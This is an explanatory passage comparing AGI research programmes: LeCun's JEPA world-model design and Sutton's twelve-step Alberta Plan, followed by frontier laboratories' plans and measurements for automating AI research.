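Researchers can agree on a test for AGI without agreeing on how to build one. A logician and a roboticist can both accept that an AGI should be able to make coffee, and each can expect their own approach to get there first. To agree on a method, one of them would have to accept that they had spent their career on the wrong approach. Agreement on milestones is therefore weak evidence that researchers know, or agree on, how to reach them.

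Milestones that don't specify a method can remain useful when progress comes in an unexpected way. The 2012 map was still usable after language models reached milestones in an order that few of its authors would have chosen, whereas progress did not follow the sequence of lessons proposed by Mikolov and colleagues. But an unexpected method can change what a test proves. A child who passes a reading exam can also do many things the exam doesn't check, such as remember last week's lesson. A model trained on a vast amount of text may pass the same exam without those abilities. Adams and colleagues recognized a version of this danger, in which someone bundles together a separate narrow program for each task, and they recommended broad families of tasks partly to discourage it.

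The best argument for such maps is that they let people with incompatible methods compare results. Adams and colleagues suggested a rough scale for doing so. Doing well on tasks covering a quarter of the 14 competence areas, in several scenarios, would be interesting progress, half would be very substantial progress, and 90% would mean that AGI was almost there. Such a map also shows where progress is uneven. In 2026 machines can read far better than they can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a difference that a single predicted date for AGI would not show. But the scale needs a full list of tasks and a way to score each one, and the 2012 paper left most of that work for later.

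## Two scientists' research programmes: LeCun and Sutton

Some researchers who doubt that scaling will reach AGI favour other methods, and two well-known ones published theirs at length in 2022. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described a design for a machine that would learn how the world works mainly by watching it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the University of Alberta, and two colleagues listed twelve steps toward an agent that never stops learning.

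### The parts of LeCun's machine

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) starts with the observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Self-driving systems train on enormous amounts of data and are still less reliable. LeCun's explanation is that people already have a world model, meaning an internal model of how things behave. A new driver can predict, without trying it, that taking a bend too fast will cause a skid. LeCun says that almost all the ideas in the paper are old and that his contribution is mostly a way of fitting them together.

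The machine has six modules. The driving examples here are only illustrations:

| Module | What it does | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors | Works out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from an action | Predicts what happens if the car brakes now |
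| Cost | Scores how bad a state is, using a fixed part for built-in drives and a trainable part (the critic) that predicts future costs | Gives a collision a very high cost, and learns that tailgating tends to lead to one |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | Chooses how to steer and brake |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Keeps track of a cyclist who is now behind a van |
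| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the task | Switches from motorway driving to parking |

To plan, the actor generates a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up how bad those states are. The machine then adjusts the actions to lower the total. Once it has a good sequence, it carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and replans. Engineers call this method model-predictive control and have long used it to control machinery. In LeCun's version, the machine learns the world model and part of the cost, which engineers normally write themselves.

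LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the machine can calculate how a slight change in an action would change the final cost. It can then improve a plan through many small corrections instead of trial and error in the real world.

Planning like this is slow, and because the machine has only one world model, it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes that once the machine has worked out good actions by planning, it should train a simpler network to go straight from the situation to the action, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

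### Predicting a summary instead of every pixel

Most of the difficulty is in the world model. A machine that learned from video by predicting the next frames pixel by pixel would use much of its capacity on details that don't matter and that nobody can predict, such as the ripples on a pond or how each leaf will move.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It takes two inputs, such as a video clip x and the clip that follows it, y. One network (an encoder) turns x into a short list of numbers called a representation, s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A third network, the predictor, is trained to predict s_y from s_x. Because it doesn't have to produce the second clip itself, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves.

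The future can also go several ways. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road, where the first clip doesn't reveal which way the car will turn. The predictor therefore gets an extra input, z, which can stand for "left" or "right". JEPA measures how badly two clips fit together by the prediction error under the best choice of z:

F(x, y) = the smallest value, over all z, of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

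Here D is a measure of distance. Suppose the representation of the later clip is just two numbers, the car's sideways position and its distance past the fork, both in metres. With z set to "left" the predictor gives (−10, 20), and with z set to "right" it gives (10, 20). If the car actually ends up at (9, 21), the squared error is 362 for "left" and 2 for "right", so F is 2 and the clips fit well. A clip with the car at (0, 20), in the field between the two roads, would have an error of 100 either way, so the machine would treat it as implausible. Without z, a predictor trained to minimise squared error on equal numbers of left and right turns would predict exactly that point in the field, because it is the average. LeCun mentions that early video predictors without such a variable produced blurry pictures, for much the same reason. (A real JEPA would learn its own representation, and the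 numbers wouldn't be so easy to read.)

There is an easy way to cheat. If both encoders output zeros for every clip, the predictor can always be right by predicting zeros, and the machine has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. The predictor could also cheat by copying the answer from z, if z were allowed to hold enough information. He therefore sets four training goals:

1. s_x should contain as much information as possible about x.
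2. s_y should contain as much information as possible about y.
3. s_y should be easy to predict from s_x.
4. z should contain as little information as possible.

These goals conflict by design, so the encoders have to keep whatever is both informative and predictable, such as the car's speed, and drop the rest. In one version of the training, VICReg, each number in a representation must vary from one example to the next, and different numbers must not simply repeat each other. An older approach teaches the machine to reject many mismatched pairs of clips, but LeCun argues that the number of pairs needed could grow exponentially with the size of the representation.

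### Planning at several levels

LeCun wants to stack JEPAs. The lowest would predict a fraction of a second ahead in detail, and higher ones would predict further ahead in less detail, much as a driver on a long trip can roughly predict the arrival time but not every lane change.

Planning would then run from the top down. Someone who wants to get to work decides to drive to the station and catch a train. Driving to the station requires leaving the house, and so on down to individual muscle movements. In LeCun's design, a high-level "action" such as reaching the station is a condition that the level below must satisfy. That level searches for actions that satisfy the condition and sets conditions for the next level down. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. A machine could predict several minutes ahead that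 the cook will mix, pour and flip, but it could predict the path of the cook's hands only over a very short time.

Planning takes much more computation when the future is uncertain. If each of 20 steps has two possible outcomes, there are about a million possible futures, so the machine needs a way to ignore most of them. LeCun suggests using existing search methods for this.

### What LeCun left open

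LeCun acknowledges that he doesn't know whether anyone can build a stacked JEPA and train it on video, though the rest of his design depends on it. He lists several ways to limit the information in the latent variable z but doesn't know which is best. He also leaves open how much a machine can learn by watching and how much it must learn by acting.

The largest gap in LeCun's proposal is the configurator, which he calls the "most mysterious" part. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals, but he doesn't specify how it would learn to do that. This is a serious omission, because choosing sensible subgoals is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. He expects the obstacles to take many years to overcome, and Meta AI warns that the work carries "no guarantees of success".

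### LeCun's results and his company

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to develop world models. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first round from investors including Nvidia and Samsung. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it would start with fundamental research and, unlike a typical AI start-up, couldn't release a product in three months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to attract funding, so companies' use of the term isn't good evidence that they have adopted LeCun's design.

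Some of the mathematics has advanced. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced a version of JEPA called LeJEPA in November 2025. In May 2026, they and David Klindt published a preprint proving that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA learns the real causes behind its data, such as an object's position and speed, instead of a convenient statistical pattern. It recovers these variables up to a rotation of the coordinates. One condition is that the variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Within the class of worlds they studied, the guarantee holds for no other distribution.

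Even the fork in the road doesn't meet this demanding condition, because a choice between left and right doesn't follow a bell curve. A system may still work well where the theorem doesn't apply, but its designers have to rely on experiments.

In one such experiment, the researchers trained LeJEPA on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the training data covered the possible positions evenly, it recovered the true joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, and so clustered in a small range of positions, R² never rose above 0.5. Tech Times also covers a second preprint from LeCun's group, which stress-tested current world models and found them brittle.

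These results bear on whether one JEPA can learn a faithful representation, though a two-joint arm is a very simple environment for testing this. They don't show that a stack of JEPAs can plan a commute, and they don't explain how the configurator would work.

AMI Labs may have gone further in private. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a short summary of a TechCrunch report from September 2026, names AMI among the companies that disclose little. Financial Express had reported in the spring, however, that AMI planned to release code openly. If the summary is accurate, outsiders now have less to check than they did when LeCun worked at Meta.

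### Sutton's twelve steps

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, put their steps in order. Their agent has four parts. Perception summarises past experience as a state, reactive policies choose actions quickly, value functions estimate how much reward lies ahead, and a transition model predicts what an action would lead to. The steps first improve the learning methods behind these parts and then assemble them:

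| Step | Aim | Earlier work that the plan mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continual supervised learning with given features | Keep learning a relationship that changes, using fixed inputs | Methods for adjusting the speed of learning, from 1988 on |
| 2. Supervised feature finding | Create useful new inputs from old ones and discard poor ones | A 2020 thesis on generating and testing features |
| 3. Continual prediction | Predict many signals from a stream of experience | A 2011 system called Horde |
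| 4. Continual control | Choose actions while still learning | None for this step |
| 5. Average-reward prediction | Predict reward per unit of time, for a task with no end | None for this step |
| 6. Continuing control problems | Collect or build endless tasks for testing | Several small test problems |
| 7. Planning with average reward | Plan in such tasks | Asynchronous dynamic programming |
| 8. Prototype-AI I | Combine the parts, with a model that looks one step ahead | Sutton's Dyna design |
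| 9. Search control and exploration | Decide which situations are worth planning about | Prioritised sweeping, 1993 |
| 10. Prototype-AI II | Invent subtasks and plan with them | A 2022 paper on subtasks by Sutton and others |
| 11. Prototype-AI III (Oak) | Keep testing every part and replace the useless ones | The "option keyboard", 2019 |
| 12. Prototype-IA | Use such an agent to strengthen the abilities of a person or another agent | A preliminary experiment, 2022 |

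In step 10 the agent would notice useful features of its situation and make a subtask of reaching each one. A robot that found doorways important might make a subtask of getting to one. It would learn a way of doing so (an option), learn to predict where the option leads and how much reward it brings, and then plan with whole options instead of single movements. In step 11 the agent would drop subtasks that never help and try new ones.

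*The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), from Sutton's research institute, Amii, reports that he describes the plan as a retreat. The group isolates each problem in the simplest setting where it occurs and tries to solve it completely there before moving on. This order is meant to expose the hard problems early, when they are easiest to study.

### Learning from a single stream of experience

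Sutton and colleagues reject the usual division between training a machine-learning system and using it. Their agent learns only from its actions and the observations and rewards it receives, without a special training set or a human teacher. Its methods work the same way at all times, a principle they call temporal uniformity.

Their reason is that the world is always far more complicated than the agent and keeps changing, so an agent that stops learning will eventually be wrong, however well it was trained. Continual learning means constantly taking in new information without losing the ability to learn more.

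Step 1 shows how small a problem they begin with. A program has to predict a number from several inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. After each example it corrects every weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

Suppose the program predicts a building's electricity use from the outdoor temperature and the result of a coin toss. If its error is 10, both inputs equal 1 and both step sizes are 0.1, each weight changes by 1, but the change to the coin's weight is pure noise. Step sizes of 0.5 for temperature and 0.001 for the coin would be much better, because the weights would then change by 5 and 0.01. An expert could choose these step sizes by hand, but Sutton and colleagues want the program to learn them, and to change them again if the tenants install air conditioning. This is a simple case of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

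They wrote in 2022 that researchers had not settled even basic questions about this simple setting, such as how much it helps to keep rescaling the inputs.

### Progress on the Alberta steps

Most of the work in the table's right-hand column came before the plan, so it shows that the steps had earlier research to build on, not that anyone had completed them. A few searches in late 2026 found no published list of the steps the group has finished.

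The clearest later results concern the early steps. Course slides from McGill University (2026) describe an experiment in which a standard image-recognition network learned to tell five kinds of picture apart, then ten, and so on up to 100. As training went on, many of the network's units went dormant, meaning they were active less than 1% of the time. The network was losing its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. A method called continual backpropagation counters this by constantly adding some random variation. The slides report similar results for a simulated ant that had to keep walking while the friction of the ground changed.

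This supports the plan's starting point, because it shows that a standard network may not keep learning as training continues. The remedy also resembles step 2, in which the agent replaces useless features with new ones. But classifying 100 kinds of picture is a long way from building the complete agents of steps 8 to 11.

### How close each plan comes to a roadmap

| | LeCun | Sutton and colleagues |
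|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps | No, a design whose parts depend on each other | Yes, twelve, though researchers may work on them out of order |
| A test for each step | No | Exact problem for step 1, vaguer aims later |
| Resources | None in the paper; his company has since raised $1.03 billion | None stated |
| Dates | None | 5–10 years for the whole plan, none for single steps |
| Argument that the end result is general intelligence | Partial and openly speculative | Partial |

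LeCun's paper gives a clear idea of the finished machine and of which part is hardest, but another laboratory couldn't use it to judge whether the work was on schedule. He argues that the machine would be generally intelligent because a good enough world model might produce common sense, and because many of the machine's modules have counterparts in the mammalian brain. He calls the first idea speculation. The second is suggestive at best, since two systems can have similar parts without similar abilities.

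The Alberta Plan comes nearer to a full roadmap than LeCun's paper does. Its steps build on one another, and a researcher who read step 1 could start work the same day. But it lacks a way to tell whether step 11 has produced anything like human intelligence. Sutton and colleagues recognise the problem, pointing out that nobody can build a complete system without the core abilities or know which abilities are core without a complete system. They propose working on both at once and accepting some wasted effort. They also expect to revise the last steps a good deal as they get closer to them.

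So LeCun's and Sutton's plans are both research programmes by the definition used for the chip industry's roadmap and its rivals, and Sutton's, the Alberta Plan, is unusually well ordered. Sources differ on whether the Alberta Plan is a plan for AGI. Sutton and colleagues describe its aim as a basic understanding of computational intelligence, while Amii presents its twelve steps as a way to reach AGI.

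Sutton and LeCun are less specific about their timelines than about their designs. Amii reports that in 2022 Sutton put the chance of someone creating an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, rising with each later year as computing gets cheaper. That estimate covers success by anyone using any method, not just the Alberta Plan. In a 2024 interview he again gave 25%, this time for understanding intelligence by 2030, and said that people should aim for that year even though they would probably fail. LeCun said in another 2024 interview that reaching human-level AI by his route would take at least a decade and probably much longer. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he gave no date even for AMI's first world model.

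### LeCun's case against language models, and the replies

LeCun accepts that language models are useful and will become more so, especially for writing code, but he denies that they will lead to human-level intelligence. In 2022 his main reason was that much of common sense doesn't appear in any text. People learn from handling objects that a full cup spills when it tips, and they rarely write it down.

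LeCun still held this view in October 2026. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a Korea Herald report, he said in Seoul that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are fairly predictable, while most real-world information is not. His evidence was that nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without being trained for it, although a teenager can learn to drive in hours.

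He also compares the data used to train a large language model with the data a small child takes in. As reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes. Kiến Thức puts the child's total at nearly 100 terabytes, though these figures multiply to about 115. A small child has therefore received at least as much data as a model trained on a large part of the internet.

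The comparison doesn't prove much, because the number of bytes in a source doesn't measure how much there is to learn from it. Most of a child's visual input is nearly identical to what came a moment before, while text is a condensed record of what millions of people have found out. The figures are still some evidence that children have a rich source of knowledge that text-only models lack.

A defender of language models can answer that the models no longer have to rely on text, because developers also train them on pictures. In the Stanford and Caltech kitchen experiment, a model guided a robot to the right drawer, which showed at least some of the practical knowledge LeCun said would be missing. He could reply that this was a small demonstration, and that choosing a drawer is much easier than controlling a hand. The comparison with the teenager is also weaker evidence against language models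 than it seems, because a new driver has already had more than 15 years of experience of the world. LeCun himself uses this experience to explain why people learn fast. The two sides therefore disagree about which kind of earlier training gives a machine the same advantage, and experiments can settle that.

LeCun concedes that language models are very good at code and mathematics. The reply that seems hardest for him to dismiss is that they may therefore be able to help researchers find whatever is missing, including a working JEPA. The frontier laboratories are counting on something like this. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never understand the physical world, he could be wrong about how much they speed up the development of a machine that does.

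The News International also reports LeCun's complaint that language models have no lasting memory of their interactions and learn nothing new from them, a criticism that overlaps with Sutton's.

### Sutton's objection to learning from prepared data

In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues contrast their approach with the common practice of training a system before use, on a prepared dataset and with human help. That description fits language models well, though the plan doesn't single them out. Sutton and colleagues give such methods low priority because they think anything that depends on human input typically fails to keep improving as computing power grows. Sutton calls this the "bitter lesson" of AI's history: methods that exploit more computing power, such as learning and search, have tended to beat methods that rely on people's insight into a problem.

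Supporters of language models can cite the same lesson in their favour. A model that predicts the next word needs nobody to label its examples, and developers have improved such models for years by adding computing power. The two sides disagree over whether a huge collection of human writing counts as raw experience or as human help. It is plausibly a bit of both, because it comes ready-made and in enormous quantities, but people had to write it and can't write more as fast as computers get cheaper. Laboratories now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. This is closer to what Sutton wants, though it still happens mostly before release.

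The usual answer on continual learning is that a model can use new information without changing its weights. It can look things up or read notes from earlier conversations, and its developers can train a replacement every few months. This works well for facts, but it is less clear that it works for skills, since a person who has spent a year in a job has usually learned more than they could write down. The loss-of-plasticity experiments suggest that training the same network for longer may not be enough either. However, those experiments used much smaller networks than today's language models, and a laboratory that can afford to start again from scratch avoids the problem.

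### Where the two programmes meet and conflict

The two agents look similar. Each has a perception module, a fast way of acting, a slower planner that uses a learned model, and a part that estimates future costs or rewards. Both papers compare the fast and slow parts to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, and LeCun cites Sutton's Dyna as an early example of planning with a model. The transition model in the Alberta Plan also resembles JEPA, because it predicts the agent's summary of the situation instead of its raw observations.

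Each plan is also most detailed where the other is weakest. Sutton and colleagues say that perception is perhaps the part of their agent they understand least, and JEPA is a proposal for learning perception. LeCun can't say how his configurator would find subgoals, and steps 10 and 11 of the Alberta Plan are a proposal for doing so. The two plans can therefore seem to form a complete plan when combined.

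The two programmes would be difficult to combine because LeCun and Sutton disagree about where knowledge should come from. LeCun wants a machine to learn as much as possible by watching, since trying things out in the real world is expensive and dangerous, whereas Sutton's agent learns from the results of its own actions. LeCun builds the machine's drives into a fixed cost module that it can use directly in its calculations. Sutton's agent receives a reward signal from outside and has to discover what earns reward. LeCun also specifies much of the structure in advance, while Sutton wants the initial design to be as simple as possible.

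The robot-arm experiment shows how the disagreement could matter in practice. An agent that learns only from its own experience will mostly see situations that its goals lead it into, and LeJEPA failed to recover the true joint angles from that kind of data. Sutton could answer that the theorem is about LeCun's method, not his, or that an agent that explores enough will see a wider range of situations. Exploration is part of step 9, but the plan doesn't yet include a method for it.

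## The plans of the frontier laboratories

OpenAI has disclosed little about its design, unlike LeCun and Sutton, but it has been more specific than they were about dates. It set out to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published figures on how much of their own research AI can do, so all three companies now treat automated research as an important measure of progress.

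### Altman's claim and the method behind it

Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025, that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The post was mostly about OpenAI's history and his brief dismissal as chief executive, and he didn't describe a method or list the problems that remained. He also wrote that there was "still so much we don't know" and that he expected more twists and turns.

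The words "as we have traditionally understood it" narrow the claim. TIME sets the claim beside OpenAI's usual definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work and so requires less than matching people at everything. Two weeks later, amid rumours that OpenAI had already reached AGI, Altman told fans to cut their expectations "100x", Fortune reported. This is compatible with the earlier claim, since OpenAI could believe it knew how to build AGI without having built it.

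Altman's other posts from this period come closer to describing a method. Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, quotes his remark that deep learning "got predictably better with scale". In February 2025, according to PC Gamer, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. As a formula:

intelligence ≈ a × log₁₀(resources) + b

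Every tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount, a. If raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion buys one such gain, the next costs another $9 billion and the one after that $90 billion. To turn this into a schedule for AGI, a planner would need a value for a and the score at which a system counts as AGI. The formula specifies neither, and there is no agreed unit for measuring intelligence.

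OpenAI's chief scientist gives a fuller account in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He traces the company's faith in scaling to about 2017, when several of its projects kept improving with more computing power. OpenAI then sought far more computing power than it had planned to use and concentrated on a few research directions that could make use of it. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. He regards new algorithms like this largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling.

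Pachocki also acknowledges that little theory supports this. He calls large training runs experiments, and the results sometimes surprise OpenAI's researchers. He says that they have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a system applies what it has learned to new situations, and that they probably won't get one soon without help from more powerful AI. Current algorithms also tend to improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. These are large gaps in a plan for AGI, because a laboratory can train a system directly on only some of the tasks people do and has to rely on generalisation for the rest.

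Altman's claim therefore fits the second of the four grades of plan, a belief that a known method will suffice. The method has a strong record, but OpenAI has never publicly explained why continuing with it should lead to AGI.

### The intern and the researcher

Altman and Pachocki announced the two dates in a livestream in October 2025. The Decoder described the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research, and the later researcher as fully autonomous and able to run its own projects. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*, the company intended to build them through better algorithms and more "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. Only the increase in test-time compute is a definite step, because researchers still have to discover the better algorithms.

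OpenAI has since described the second step in two other ways:

| Date | What OpenAI expects by March 2028 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" |
| June 2026 | AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its own researchers |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision on deep learning and alignment |

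The June wording comes from Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats it as a retreat from full autonomy but leaves open whether the reasons were technical or social. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, so they may have changed their minds about what they want, or at least about what to promise in public.

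To pass the October 2025 version, a system would have to carry out a substantial project from start to finish. But OpenAI could claim to have passed the June version with people still choosing every project and checking every result, because nobody has said how large a "significant fraction" is. None of the three versions specifies a pass mark or a judge.

### Whether the first step was met

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

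Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use coding agents, models that write and run programs with some independence. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's list prices. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had more computing power.

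Two smaller details are more persuasive because they don't depend on OpenAI's spending. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding support sessions. Agents seem to have become good at fixing problems that people used to bring to colleagues.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks.

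Those interventions don't refute OpenAI's claim, since its definition of an intern allows for human direction and human interns need plenty of help. A bigger problem is that a task of 4–8 hours is at most one day's work, while the definition refers to tasks that take a few days. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so an agent that completed only one such task in ten would still fit it. OpenAI probably met its target as worded, but if it had missed, an outsider would have had trouble showing it.

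### The 15-minute horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam drew a much less favorable figure from the same data. He looked for the longest tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish without help 80% of the time. The agents succeeded unaided on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, so he put the 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes. July's results were about the same as the average for the whole seven months. An automated researcher would have to complete a long series of tasks over weeks or months, and its failures would add up, as they would for the coffee-making robot, unless it noticed and repaired them.

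This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents were unreliable, but the figure depends heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November with results up to October:

| Length of task for a person | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
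| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 50% horizon for October would be about two hours, many times the 80% horizon. A flat 80% horizon can also hide progress on longer tasks, because it depends almost entirely on how agents do on the shortest ones. Agents may fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. In November, Naam tried to correct for such failures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and still got a horizon of only about 16 minutes for OpenAI. Using a similar chart from Google DeepMind, he got about nine minutes for Google.

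Which standard matters depends on how easily a researcher can find failures. A 46% success rate on half a day's work is very useful if a researcher can see at a glance that an agent has failed, but it is of little use if finding the error takes as long as doing the task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct, so the second situation does occur.

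The rise between March and October also calls for some caution, because OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. They could have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would inflate the improvement, or begun to hand over more ambitious ones, which would hide some of it.

### Which parts of research agents can do

The kind of task matters as much as its length. The figures below come from the November update, by way of Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

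| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Watching over training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models in | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI calls this unevenness a jagged frontier. Agents are best at monitoring and explaining, and much weaker at building what a new model depends on. This weakness complicates the plan, because an automated researcher would have to build training environments for its successor.

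OpenAI also asked its staff who had come up with the core ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety still credited people with every idea.

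These answers are a few recollections, and it is hard to say afterwards who contributed what to a conversation. Still, they bear directly on a distinction that most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 drew between carrying out research and having ideas worth pursuing. Agents had rapidly improved at carrying out research but had only begun to contribute worthwhile ideas. According to Infobae, researchers complained that the agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that people had to check closely. But one said they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

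The staff clearly value the tools. iXBT reports that in a separate survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent would have given up as much as 40% of their team, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, and people overstate such things, but the respondents were at least thinking about their own work.

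### Anthropic's index and its pace of progress

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) dates the 1% figure to March and says that people supervised only the general direction of this work. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the company's research tasks, by Naam's reading of Anthropic's chart, and completed none of them with full autonomy. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the numbers deserve some suspicion. They also can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic measures a share of all research work and OpenAI measures a success rate on tasks of a certain length.

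AI can lead a good deal of research without speeding it up very much. Suppose AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 26%, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if AI did its share instantly. This estimate is rough because it treats the 26% as a share of working time and ignores any help Claude gives with the other tasks. AI would have to take over at least half of the work before the pace could double. OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

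In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, which was consistent with this arithmetic. By November its assessment had apparently changed. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024–25. He takes this to mean that the company had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

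METR, a nonprofit that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. Naam says METR estimated that the company's private index of model capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

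The 80% figure is a guess. If it is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the index would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before. That would be a large effect, and it would make the September finding look cautious or out of date. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that part of the progress the public could see was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company can move quickly for a while by copying known improvements without being any better at discovering new ones, and filling in the missing steps on a route to AGI requires new discoveries.

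In issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that he believes "AI research will be end-to-end automated". He called this a reluctant view because the implications were so large, and based it on evidence that AI can already do many parts of the work. His argument, like OpenAI's, is about who will do the research and leaves open what the research will find.

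### Hassabis and Sutskever

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is more openly undecided about the method. He has said that scaling may be enough to reach AGI, or that one or two further breakthroughs may be needed. A laboratory that is unsure can sensibly push its current models as far as they will go while other teams look for new methods. His estimate of "one or two" may reflect some idea of what is missing, or it may be a guess based on how often breakthroughs came in the past.

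Ilya Sutskever is further from Altman's position, though he co-founded OpenAI and did as much as anyone to establish scaling there. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He said that today's models generalise much worse than people do, and that he had ideas about why but wouldn't discuss them publicly. He now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, so he has an obvious reason to keep those ideas private and an interest in persuading investors that OpenAI's approach is reaching its limits.

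Outsiders can't tell whether Sutskever has a full research programme or two promising ideas. His position does show that researchers at the frontier laboratories disagree about scaling with one another as well as with university researchers. It also makes it harder to treat Altman's "we know how" as the shared view of insiders. However, Sutskever left OpenAI before it released its first reasoning model, and he may have underestimated how far that method would go.

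### A plan for finding the remaining steps

The chip engineers' roadmap listed the problems the industry had to solve and when. The intern and the researcher in OpenAI's sequence are instead tools for doing research, which OpenAI expects to help discover whatever AGI still requires. Pachocki describes automated research as "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", since a laboratory could use computing power to do research as well as to train larger models.

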